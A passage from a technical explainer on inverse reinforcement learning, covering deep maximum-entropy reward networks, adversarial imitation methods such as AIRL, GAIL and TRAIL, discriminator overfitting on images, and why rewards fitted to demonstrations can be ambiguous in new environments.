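When transitions are random, the formula is approximate. Gleave and Toyer explain that it assumes the recorded transitions occur in their true proportions, which is reasonable for a large set of demonstrations. In a small set, the demonstrator may have reached some states by chance, and the gradient update raises the reward for those states as if the demonstrator had sought them out.

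### One training iteration

The smallest useful network for the four roads has a single hidden unit, with the output

h = max(0, w₁ × narrow + w₂ × busy − 1)

and the reward R = v × h. Suppose that training has reached w₁ = w₂ = 1.2 and v = −0.5. The network first computes a reward for every road. The algorithm then finds the learner's behaviour under these rewards. On a map with many junctions it would need the backward and forward passes, but here the commuter makes only one choice, so the probability of each road is exp(R) divided by the total. Subtracting these probabilities from the commuter's shares gives the error signal.

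| Road | h | Reward | Learner's share | Commuter's share | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and quiet | 0 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.300 | −0.002 |
| Narrow | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.274 | 0.300 | +0.026 |
| Busy | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.274 | 0.300 | +0.026 |
| Narrow and busy | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0.150 | 0.100 | −0.050 |

Backpropagation turns the four errors into a gradient for each parameter. The derivative of R with respect to v is h, so the gradient for v is 0.026 × 0.2 + 0.026 × 0.2 − 0.050 × 1.4 ≈ −0.060. The derivative with respect to w₁ is v on narrow roads where the hidden unit is active, and zero elsewhere, so the gradient for w₁ is −0.5 × (0.026 − 0.050) ≈ 0.012. The gradient for w₂ is the same. Adding the full gradients to the parameters gives v = −0.560 and w₁ = w₂ = 1.212. After this iteration, the learner takes the narrow, busy road 14.0% of the time, down from 15.0%.

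In practice, the update also includes a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero to discourage overfitting. Wulfmeier and colleagues mention two other standard precautions, adding noise to the training data and switching off random units during training. They chose the size of their network by checking how probable it made demonstrations withheld from training.

### A target that moves

Training stops making progress when Σ D̃ₛ ∂R(s)/∂θ = Σ Dₛ ∂R(s)/∂θ. The network's derivatives replace the features, so the algorithm matches the demonstrator's average derivatives instead of average minutes or tolls. These derivatives change whenever the parameters do. In the example, the derivative for v is h, and its average over the commuter's mornings is 0.260 before the update and 0.270 after it, even though the recordings are the same. So an engineer can no longer say in advance which quantities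 the learner will match.

The problem also stops being convex. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) state in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the maximum-entropy loss is convex, meaning it has no false minima, whenever the reward is linear in its parameters, but a network's reward isn't linear. If training had started from w₁ = w₂ = 0.4, the hidden unit would output zero on all four roads. The learner would take each road a quarter of the time, with errors as large as −0.15, but every gradient would be zero and the parameters would never move. The best solution also isn't unique, since v = −1.10 with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v = −2.20 with w₁ = w₂ = 0.75 both fit the commuter exactly.

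Two runs on the same demonstrations can therefore end with different rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that most IRL methods have this problem, which matters when users need robust and reproducible results. Wulfmeier and colleagues handled it by restarting from a few random points, as Levine and colleagues had.

A larger network may have enough parameters to change each state's reward independently. The gradient then vanishes only when D̃ₛ = Dₛ in every state, as if each state had its own indicator feature. If the frequencies were exact, the learner would earn the demonstrator's return under any reward that depends on the state, linear or not. But with a finite sample, the network overfits by pushing the reward of every unvisited state toward minus infinity, as happened to the weight on the commuter's unused route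 C.

Images make this worse, because almost no image occurs twice. A big enough network could fit the demonstrations by giving a high reward to the recorded images and a low reward to all others. Only the penalty on the parameters in the objective could prevent this. Whether it happens depends on the size of the network, how long training lasts and how readily the network gives similar images similar rewards.

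### Training every layer or only the last

The output layer of a reward network is usually linear, so the network can be thought of as a feature extractor followed by a weighted sum. In *end-to-end* training, the error signal adjusts both parts. The alternative is to train the feature extractor on something else or design it by hand, then *freeze* it and adjust only the final weights.

Freezing the feature extractor brings back the linear theory, so the problem is convex and the learner matches the demonstrator's average of each feature. The sampling bounds for k fixed features also apply, as long as the feature extractor wasn't trained on the same demonstrations. But the final weights can't repair a poor feature. If the engineer freezes the hidden unit at w₁ = w₂ = 1.2, the best value for v is about −0.82, and the learner takes the four roads 33%, 28%, 28% and 11% of the time. It matches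 the average of h, but still treats narrow roads and busy roads as slightly unpleasant in themselves.

End-to-end training can match the shares of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% exactly. This is an improvement if the shares come from a thousand mornings. If they come from ten, the remaining errors of 1 to 3 percentage points are far smaller than the uncertainty in the recordings, so removing them only fits noise. End-to-end training also has to learn both the features and their weights from the same few demonstrations.

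Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki use fixed features for tasks with continuous states. They generate a large set of candidates from powers and products of the state variables, then keep those whose totals along a trajectory correlate with the trajectory's probability. Matching the averages of x and x² also matches the variance of x, so the learner reproduces the general shape of the demonstrator's behaviour without a network. The approach suits a few dozen robot state variables better than camera images, because an image has hundreds of millions of products of pixel pairs.

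Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) combine the two approaches in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They add a linear term to the network's reward, using the outputs of one of the network's hidden layers as features. They fit the linear weights so that the learner moves away from its own failed attempts, and train the network on successful demonstrations by backpropagation. The features in the linear term therefore change as the network trains.

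### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested their network on 32 by 32 Objectworld maps. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy but took a random action 30% of the time. One set of tests used the distances to the nearest object of each colour as features. Another used yes-or-no indicators of whether each distance was below each of 32 thresholds, which gave 64 features for two colours. The researchers measured the expected value difference on the training map and on new random maps, and repeated each test eight times.

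The linear reward did badly, as expected. The Gaussian process found a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network needed more to do as well, even though it was tiny. In the first version of the paper, it had two hidden layers of three units each. With two distances as input, that made 25 parameters for a map of 1,024 cells, too few to match every cell's frequency separately.

Both methods coped fairly well with distractor colours, but the network overfitted slightly more on new maps as the number of distractors grew. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that the network used its spare capacity to fit the noise from the distractors. This problem is relevant to images, which consist mostly of distractors. The first version of the paper plots these results, while the expanded version mentions the overfitting but omits the plots.

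Rusu and colleagues reran deep maximum-entropy IRL on Objectworld in 2026, with 50 objects on each map. They compared it with a reward that has only one parameter per feature:

R(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²

Here θ is a learned point in feature space and d is the distance from it in a hyperbolic space, whose curvature makes volume grow exponentially with radius. This reward outperformed the network on both the training maps and new maps, and kept its advantage as the number of objects increased. Being able to represent almost any reward is therefore not enough to make a network the best choice, even on the kind of benchmark its inventors used.

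They also fitted both rewards to the paths of visitors in a museum gallery, using 18 recorded paths for training. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. The hyperbolic reward predicted the held-out paths better, although it had only 15 parameters and the network had 1,601. The comparison used only four test paths, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. When they varied the distances to two exhibits and held everything else fixed, the network's reward was close to a sum of two effects, one for each exhibit. The network could have represented an interaction between the exhibits, as the hyperbolic reward did, but it didn't learn one from the 18 paths.

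The network's clearest success came on a benchmark called Binaryworld, in which every cell of a grid is randomly red or blue. Each cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the network learned this reward accurately and did much better than the linear reward, the Gaussian process and Choi and Kim's conjunctions, including on new maps.

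Each rival method struggles with this task for a different reason. A linear reward can't rise at four blue cells and then fall at five. Conjunctions can describe the reward only by listing individual colour patterns, of which there are 2⁹ = 512. The Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar rewards, which is wrong here. Changing the colour of one cell in a pattern with four blue cells leaves either five, with a negative reward, or three, with a reward of zero, so all nine of the pattern's closest neighbours have a different reward. The Gaussian process learned correct rewards for some of the patterns in the demonstrations but predicted rewards badly for unseen patterns.

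A network can count the blue cells. Suppose three hidden units each add up the nine inputs and switch from 0 to 1 when the total passes 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 respectively. If the output layer gives them weights of 1, −2 and 1, the reward is 0 for up to three blue cells, 1 for four, −1 for five and 0 for six or more. This reward depends only on how many cells are blue, so it also applies to patterns that no demonstration contained.

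Methods that learn intermediate features have an advantage on Binaryworld, but they don't have to be neural networks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) stacked several Gaussian processes so that the outputs of one became the features of the next. They report better results than earlier methods on Objectworld, highway driving and Binaryworld, with few demonstrations. Their method tracks its uncertainty about the learned features, which helps to guard against overfitting, but the calculations are feasible only with an elaborate approximation.

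### Learning features from the raw grid

In all of these tests, the researchers had already computed useful features such as distances. In the expanded version of their paper, Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried removing this step. The input for each cell showed only which objects were in that cell, so the network had to learn to detect what was nearby. It had five layers, and the first two were convolutional, which means they applied the same 3 by 3 filters at every position on the map.

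With enough demonstrations, the network performed almost as well on both benchmarks as it had with ready-made features. It needed more demonstrations because the filters added parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that learned features could not have outperformed the ready-made ones here, since the true reward was a direct function of the ready-made ones. They expect learned features to be more useful on real images, where converting the raw data into hand-made features loses information.

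The network's shape helped it considerably. With two layers of 3 by 3 filters, the network's reward for each cell depends on a 5 by 5 block. In Objectworld, the true reward depends on colour 1 within a distance of 3, and the block contains 25 of the 29 cells in that area. In Binaryworld, a single filter covers the whole block that determines the reward. With real images, nobody knows in advance how large the relevant area is, and it may change with the camera's distance from the scene.

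Later papers sometimes overstate what this work handled. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) cites it as an example of extending maximum-entropy IRL to high-dimensional observations. The "pixels" in these experiments were cells of a small map. With two colours, a 5 by 5 block contains 50 numbers, each 0 or 1, compared with 28,224 brightness values for an Atari game. The objects always looked the same, with no shadows, changes of viewpoint or objects hidden behind others.

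The algorithm also had the full table of transition probabilities and could compute how often the learner would visit each of the 1,024 cells, so the experiments tested the reward network without the added problem of estimating those visits. None of the experiments used camera images. Wulfmeier and colleagues left raw images to future work and suggested first training the network on images without demonstrations, so that the demonstrations would only have to refine its features.

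## Learning rewards from images with a discriminator

With camera images, an algorithm has to estimate the partition function from samples. Guided cost learning does this with importance weights, which become unreliable on long trajectories. Adversarial methods instead use a classifier, which needs only examples of the demonstrator's and the learner's behavior.

### A classifier in place of the partition function

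The discriminator comes from *generative adversarial networks*, which train two networks against each other. A generator produces examples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. In imitation learning, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real examples. Suppose the demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability p(τ) and the learner produces it with probability q(τ). If the discriminator gets equally many examples from each, its best possible output for τ is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)).

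The learner's own policy supplies q(τ), so the discriminator only has to estimate p(τ). Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, gave this estimate the maximum-entropy form:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

The log odds, ln D − ln(1 − D), are then R(τ) − ln Z − ln q(τ), so training the discriminator is logistic regression with −ln Z as the constant term. The paper proves that the Z that minimizes the classification loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward parameters at this Z is the maximum-entropy gradient.

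In the toll example, the maximum-entropy distribution gave the routes with zero, one and two tolls probabilities of about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. If the commuter follows this distribution and the learner takes each route a third of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.65, 0.45 and 0.26, or log odds of 0.61, −0.22 and −1.05. The log odds fall by 0.83 per toll, so the discriminator has recovered the toll weight of −0.83. Adding ln(1/3) to the log odds of the toll-free route gives −ln Z ≈ −0.48, so Z is about 1.62, the same as the sum over all three routes. The estimate still comes from samples, so it can be far off if the learner never tries the good trajectories.

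### Adversarial IRL

Classifying whole trajectories works badly in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that it led to high variance and very poor learning, so they classified single steps. The discriminator in their method, *adversarial IRL* (AIRL), is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the learner's current policy. The algorithm runs the policy to collect examples, trains f to tell them from the demonstrations, improves the policy with the log odds as its reward, and repeats. The log odds simplify to f(s, a) − ln π(a|s). Since the average of −ln π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, the learner maximises f plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

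Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best classifier outputs D = ½ everywhere. That output requires exp(f) = π, so f converges to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. In the causal-entropy equations, this logarithm equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the *advantage* of the action. As a reward, it only describes which actions the demonstrator tends to take, and it may be useless on a new map.

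To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms can absorb the part of the advantage that comes from where an action leads, leaving g as the reward. They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if transitions are deterministic and satisfy a technical condition, and the true reward depends only on the state.

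### Generative adversarial imitation and feature matching

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a discriminator that doesn't contain the policy's probabilities. Like maximum-entropy feature matching, GAIL keeps the policy's entropy high while minimising the largest gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's returns under any reward in a chosen class.

Feature matching allows only reward functions that are weighted sums of fixed features. If any reward function is allowed, the learner has to match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching is useless with a finite sample, because it rules out every state-action pair missing from the recordings.

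GAIL allows any function but penalises it in a way that turns the gap into a classification problem. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the result as

max over D of (average of ln D(s, a) for the demonstrator + average of ln(1 − D(s, a)) for the learner)

With an ideal discriminator, this minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two distributions over states and actions, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they don't overlap. GAIL doesn't produce a reusable reward, because its discriminator outputs ½ everywhere if training succeeds, and a constant reward makes every policy equally good.

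The upper limit of 0.69 is a problem for images. Two recordings of the same drive almost never contain the same frame, so a perfect discriminator gives a divergence of 0.69 whether the learner drives well or drives into a wall. The method can guide the learner only if the discriminator cannot separate the frames perfectly.

### How the discriminator memorises the recordings

Perfect separation is easy when there are more pixels than frames. A weighted sum of d pixel values can divide d + 1 images into two groups in any way, as long as no image is an exact combination of the others. For the Atari input, d + 1 is 28,225. A typical round of training might use about 1,000 frames from the demonstrations and 1,000 from the learner. Even a linear classifier could separate these using accidental details, and a deep network can do so more easily.

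Suppose a learner has to imitate the commuter from camera recordings of three wet mornings. At first it drives onto the pavement, and the discriminator can use the car's position in the lane to tell the learner from the commuter. As the learner improves, position becomes less informative, and the discriminator relies more on accidental details of the recordings, such as shiny tarmac or a van parked outside the office. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) describe this shift in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* and note that it is especially harmful when the learner can't control those details.

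Eventually the discriminator's output D might be 0.99 on every recorded frame and 0.01 on every frame from the learner, whether or not the car is in its lane. GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is then 0.01 everywhere the learner goes, and AIRL's reward, the log odds, is −4.6, so neither indicates which way to steer. According to *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), the learner can also settle in states that correspond to no meaningful behaviour.

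An uninformative reward can still affect behaviour through its sign. GAIL's reward is always positive, so a learner gains by making episodes last longer, while a negative reward encourages it to end them early. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests that this incentive to end episodes early is the likely reason AIRL did poorly on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-style games. A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is, because in games where survival earns points, a learner can score well without having learned much from the demonstrations.

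Żołna and colleagues tested the extreme case by replacing the discriminator with an oracle that gave 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every frame from the learner. With the oracle, a simulated robot learning to lift a block earned about half as much reward as with their own method. It may have learned this much because the demonstrations were also in its training data. When they added two irrelevant blocks to the scene, it learned nothing.

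### Eight demonstrations of two video games

Tucker and colleagues adapted AIRL to video games in 2018. They trained an expert policy on each game's true score, recorded eight trajectories from it, and gave the algorithm these recordings without the score. For their baseline, they changed AIRL as little as possible, replacing the policy and reward networks with convolutional ones and allowing discrete actions. It never did better than random play on Atari games.

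Tucker and colleagues blamed the instability of adversarial training and made two changes to reduce it. AIRL had trained the discriminator on the learner's most recent run of 1,024 frames and an equal number of demonstration frames. They enlarged this dataset by collecting several runs before each discriminator update. They also rescaled the reward to a fixed mean and standard deviation after each update, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm relies on estimates of future reward that go out of date when the discriminator changes.

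A third change addressed the shortage of demonstrations. An autoencoder compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, and the reward network received this list instead of the pixels. The policy still received the images, because the learner can collect as many frames of its own play as it needs.

The first test was Catcher, a game in which the player catches falling blocks with a paddle, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. The baseline scored some points, and the best versions came close to the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger dataset. The autoencoder made no difference, perhaps because the images were simple. Results varied widely between runs.

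Enduro, an Atari racing game, has curved roads, other cars and colours that change over time. The baseline scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger dataset, the algorithm scored some points with or without the autoencoder, but the expert scored over 400. The learned policies accelerated and stayed on the road but hadn't learned to avoid other cars.

To test for overfitting, Tucker and colleagues gave the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert and measured how often it mistook them for the learner's. They took any rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting. That threshold is lenient for Enduro, where the learner played so much worse than the expert that a good discriminator should have made far fewer mistakes.

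Enlarging the dataset greatly reduced the error rate in both games. On Enduro, the autoencoder helped even more, giving a lower error rate with 1,024 frames than raw pixels did with more than 16,000. But dataset size had the greater effect on how well the learner played. According to the paper's closing discussion, the autoencoder substantially improved performance. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results, in which the autoencoder had no benefit on Catcher and a smaller effect than dataset size on Enduro. Recognising new expert play is evidently not enough for a discriminator to provide a useful reward. It also has to rank the learner's own attempts, which the held-out test didn't measure.

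### The missing ball

An autoencoder can discard information that the reward depends on. Tucker and colleagues found that standard designs often failed to reproduce small objects, and that the ball in Pong sometimes almost vanished from the reconstructed image. These designs minimise the average error over all pixels. A ball that covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame takes up less than 0.1% of the area, so replacing it with background barely increases the error. A reward network that receives the compressed version then cannot recover the ball's position.

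Their alternative relies on simple games using only a few colours. For each pixel, the network outputs the probability that it belongs to each of several classes, which each have a typical brightness and spread. The network learns the brightnesses, spreads and class probabilities together by maximising the likelihood of the real frames. If the background class has a narrow spread, a bright pixel is almost impossible under it, so the penalty is large unless the network assigns some probability to a brighter class.

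This design reconstructed the ball much more sharply, although its mean squared error was about the same as a conventional autoencoder's. The similar errors confirm that mean squared error depends little on the ball.

Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits. They trained the autoencoder on frames from random play, which seldom reaches the later parts of a game. The autoencoder is also still trained to reproduce everything on the screen, including details irrelevant to the reward.

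### Limiting what the discriminator can know

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, restricted the information that reaches the discriminator. An encoder turns each observation s into a bell-shaped distribution E(z|s) over codes z, and the discriminator has to classify a code drawn at random from it. The encoder must satisfy

average of KL(E(z|s) ‖ N(0, I)) ≤ I_c

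where KL is the relative entropy and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve. The constraint pushes the codes for demonstrations and for the learner's observations towards the same bell curve, so they overlap. Distinguishing perfectly between two equally likely sources takes one bit of information, so a limit below one bit makes perfect separation impossible. The algorithm enforces the limit with a penalty that grows while the codes carry too much information and shrinks while they carry less than the limit.

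In their main experiments, they trained a simulated humanoid to perform acrobatic skills, each from one motion-capture recording. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians. A *gradient penalty* discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
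| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GAIL with both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by more than half on every skill except running, which GAIL could already do. These tests used body positions, not images. In a harder test, the humanoid had to learn to run from a single video clip of 64 by 64 colour frames, or 12,288 numbers per frame. Only the version with the bottleneck succeeded, while GAIL and a reward based on the pixel-by-pixel difference from the video both failed. The discriminator with the bottleneck responded mainly to coherent patches around the runner, while GAIL's responses had less structure. This is strong evidence that the bottleneck can help with pixels, but the test covered one skill and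 used a computer-generated video with no clutter.

Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL and tested whether the learned reward transferred. They learned a reward in one maze and used it to train a new policy in that maze's mirror image. In the harder of two mazes, policies trained on AIRL's reward had an average return of −0.2. The average was 74.0 when the reward was learned with the bottleneck, and 156.5 when it was learned with the bottleneck and a gradient penalty. The expert's return was 153.2. The observations in these mazes were two-dimensional, so the experiment doesn't establish that a reward learned from pixels would transfer.

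### Making it forget the irrelevant blocks

A general limit on information doesn't specify which information to discard. Żołna and colleagues encountered this problem when training simulated robot arms from 100 human demonstrations per task, using 64 by 64 pixel camera images and readings from the arms' own sensors. When they added two irrelevant blocks to a block-lifting task, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the learner.

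The researchers confirmed the cause by starting the learner's episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations. The discriminator could then no longer use memorised positions to identify the learner's episodes, and GAIL did much better. They argue that general regularisation can't prevent this memorisation, because the discriminator must detect block positions in the image to determine whether the robot is lifting the right block, and the same ability lets it memorise where the other blocks are.

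Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. The robot has barely moved by then, so any difference between the demonstrator's early frames and the learner's is irrelevant to the task. The discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ ½] × G(early frames)

where G is the log probability it gives to the correct labels. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator does at least as well as chance on the early frames, training therefore pushes it to classify them worse.

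TRAIL also restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This keeps successful frames rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator continues to classify success as the demonstrator's behaviour. GAIL with these restarts is the fairest comparison for TRAIL. The maximum reward in the table is 200. Image augmentation means randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the images.

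| Task | Method | With image augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | GAIL with restarts | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lift a block | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift a block, two irrelevant blocks present | GAIL with restarts | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift a block, two irrelevant blocks present | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

The harder task required both the early-frame constraint and augmentation. TRAIL also reached the human operators' level on stacking and insertion tasks. A simpler method, feeding the images through a fixed, untrained convolutional network before a tiny discriminator, also gave reasonable results with the irrelevant blocks, because it made the blocks' positions harder for the discriminator to exploit.

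The constraint works only for differences that exist in the early frames. It would not cover a shadow that appears halfway through the demonstrations, so an engineer would have to find other frames that show the shadow but no purposeful behaviour.

### Half a million trained agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared ordinary regularisers on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot-control tasks, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the algorithm received only every twentieth step of each.

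*Spectral normalisation*, which limits how strongly each layer of the discriminator can amplify changes in its input, was the best of seven regularisers overall. The gradient penalty came close, as did two standard supervised-learning methods, *dropout* (which switches off random units during training) and *weight decay* (which pulls parameters towards zero). The discriminator needed no regulariser on the four easiest tasks. Without a regulariser, it often worked best with a learning rate over a hundred times lower than the policy's, which suggests that training it slowly also regularises it.

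Orsini and colleagues also compared human demonstrations with demonstrations from trained policies on two tasks. With human demonstrations, regularisation helped more and smaller discriminators worked better, probably because it is easier to overfit to human quirks. Tucker and colleagues used only artificial experts, so their results may overstate how well their method would learn from human players.

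All ten tasks used the robot's physical state as input, so the ranking may not hold for images. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation on images and found that it helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when irrelevant objects were present.

### Results from pixels in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result that includes a reward doesn't use a discriminator. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a convolutional network to output a probability distribution over Q*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s. They then compute the reward in one step:

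R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q*(s′, a′))

QVIRL avoids the planning loop and gives a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. It was tested on two Atari games with 20 demonstrations from a trained policy. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method, also learns Q-values but gives only a single estimate of each. AVRIL is an earlier method that estimates uncertainty about the reward.

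| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

A perfect score in Pong is 21, so imitation from pixels has improved a lot since 2018. But cloning scores 19.1 with the same 20 demonstrations, so Pong is too easy to show what a reward adds. The advantage of QVIRL and IQ-Learn over cloning is clearer in Space Invaders. The Atari scores measure the policy learned with the reward, not a new policy trained on it, so they don't establish that the reward is reusable. Bajgar and colleagues note that training shapes the estimates only where there are data, and they recommend adding recordings of non-expert behaviour.

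Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the amount of demonstration data further in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*. They report that recent methods need 5 to 20 episodes. For six Atari games, they used only a tenth of a recording that ends when the player loses the first life. Their algorithm adds two bonuses to a GAIL-style reward, one for visiting unfamiliar states and one for reaching states that a model trained on the demonstration predicts badly. They report scores above the demonstrator's.

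The second bonus suits games in which new scenery usually means progress, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity can lead a learner to pursue goals that the demonstrations don't imply. The result is a policy, and its success is little evidence that the algorithm inferred what the demonstrator wanted. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) warns that adversarial methods depend heavily on how well the demonstrations cover the task, and that having fewer demonstrations makes this problem worse.

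Much other recent work on images also aims only to learn a policy. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes discriminators that score image patches separately, discriminators that work on compressed images, and diffusion models used as discriminators. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies that take images and language as input, uses the discriminator's log odds as a reward but leaves out the parts of AIRL designed to recover a reusable reward. For robots, *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes inferring rewards from high-dimensional observations as difficult without strong built-in assumptions or access to the underlying state.

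Preventing memorisation doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game in which players hit a ball with pegs, trained GAIL on single steps of the game's state. The discriminator was right 55–60% of the time, which would normally be a sign that training is going well, but the learner played badly. When the researchers varied the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew. It had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is true but isn't enough to win. The researchers had included the same distance in the hand-written reward that trained the expert, and they suggest using discriminators to find such terms even when the discriminators fail as rewards.

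## Why a reward that fits the demonstrations can be wrong in new states

More recordings of expert play would probably not have corrected the discriminator that rewarded keeping the peg close to the ball, because experts do stay close and each new recording would have shown the same pattern. More demonstrations of the same kind will fix a reward that is wrong because there were too few, but not one that would fit the demonstrations perfectly however many the algorithm received.

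### Two features that always occur together

Suppose the commuter chooses between a river road and a hill road that take equally long. The river road has a view of the water and a smooth surface, and the hill road has neither. The commuter takes the river road on 80% of mornings. Under the maximum-entropy model, the river road's return must then exceed the hill road's by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If w₁ is the weight on the view and w₂ the weight on the surface, any pair with w₁ + w₂ ≈ 1.39 fits the demonstrations.

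The city then replaces both roads with a smooth inland road and a rough track along the river. A commuter who cares only about the view will take the track 80% of the time, and one who cares only about the surface will take it 20% of the time. The old recordings fit both commuters equally well.

With ten recorded mornings, the 80% figure has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which falls to 0.4 with 10,000 mornings. The extra recordings improve the estimate of w₁ + w₂ but leave w₁ − w₂ as uncertain as before. Recording a few mornings on the new roads would do far more to reduce that uncertainty.

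Maximising entropy doesn't help here either, because every pair of weights that adds up to 1.39 gives the same distribution over trajectories. Which pair the model learns therefore depends on the training procedure. If both weights start at zero, they always have the same gradient, so both end at 0.69 and the model predicts an even split between the new roads. But if the engineer changes the units and records the view as 2 instead of 1, its gradient is twice as large. The view then accounts for 1.11 of the 1.39, and the model predicts that the commuter will take the track 70% of the time.

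### What unlimited data from one environment determines

No demonstration visited the new roads, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays ambiguous even if the demonstrator visits every state and tries every action infinitely often. They assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model and that the algorithm knows the transitions and the discount factor. The rewards that fit are again ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states), where v can be any function. They proved that v is the value function under the resulting reward. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers remain free.

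Their numerical example had 10 states and 5 actions, which leaves 10 of the reward's 50 values undetermined. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and trained it from six random starting points. The learned rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward.

Behaviour reveals an action's total advantage, but not how much of it comes immediately and how much later. In the original commute, with a reward of −0.1 per minute and −0.3 per toll, the river route is ahead by 0.5 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reward that instead gives the river route no lead on the first half and a lead of 0.76 on the second predicts the same choices. If roadworks then swap the connections, so that the river road leads to the roundabout and the hill road to the toll bridge, the river road is still better by 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 under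 the true reward, but the hill road is better by 0.68 under the other.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. Even infinite demonstrations from a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator can't determine the reward of transitions that the demonstrator can't reach. They also can't show whether the reward includes *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ. Shaping is harmless when Φ(s′) is evaluated at the state the agent actually reaches, because the additions then cancel along a trajectory except for a term that depends only on the starting state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the shaping term has to use the average of Φ(s′) under the old transitions, so it stops cancelling when the transitions change,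 as in the roadworks example.

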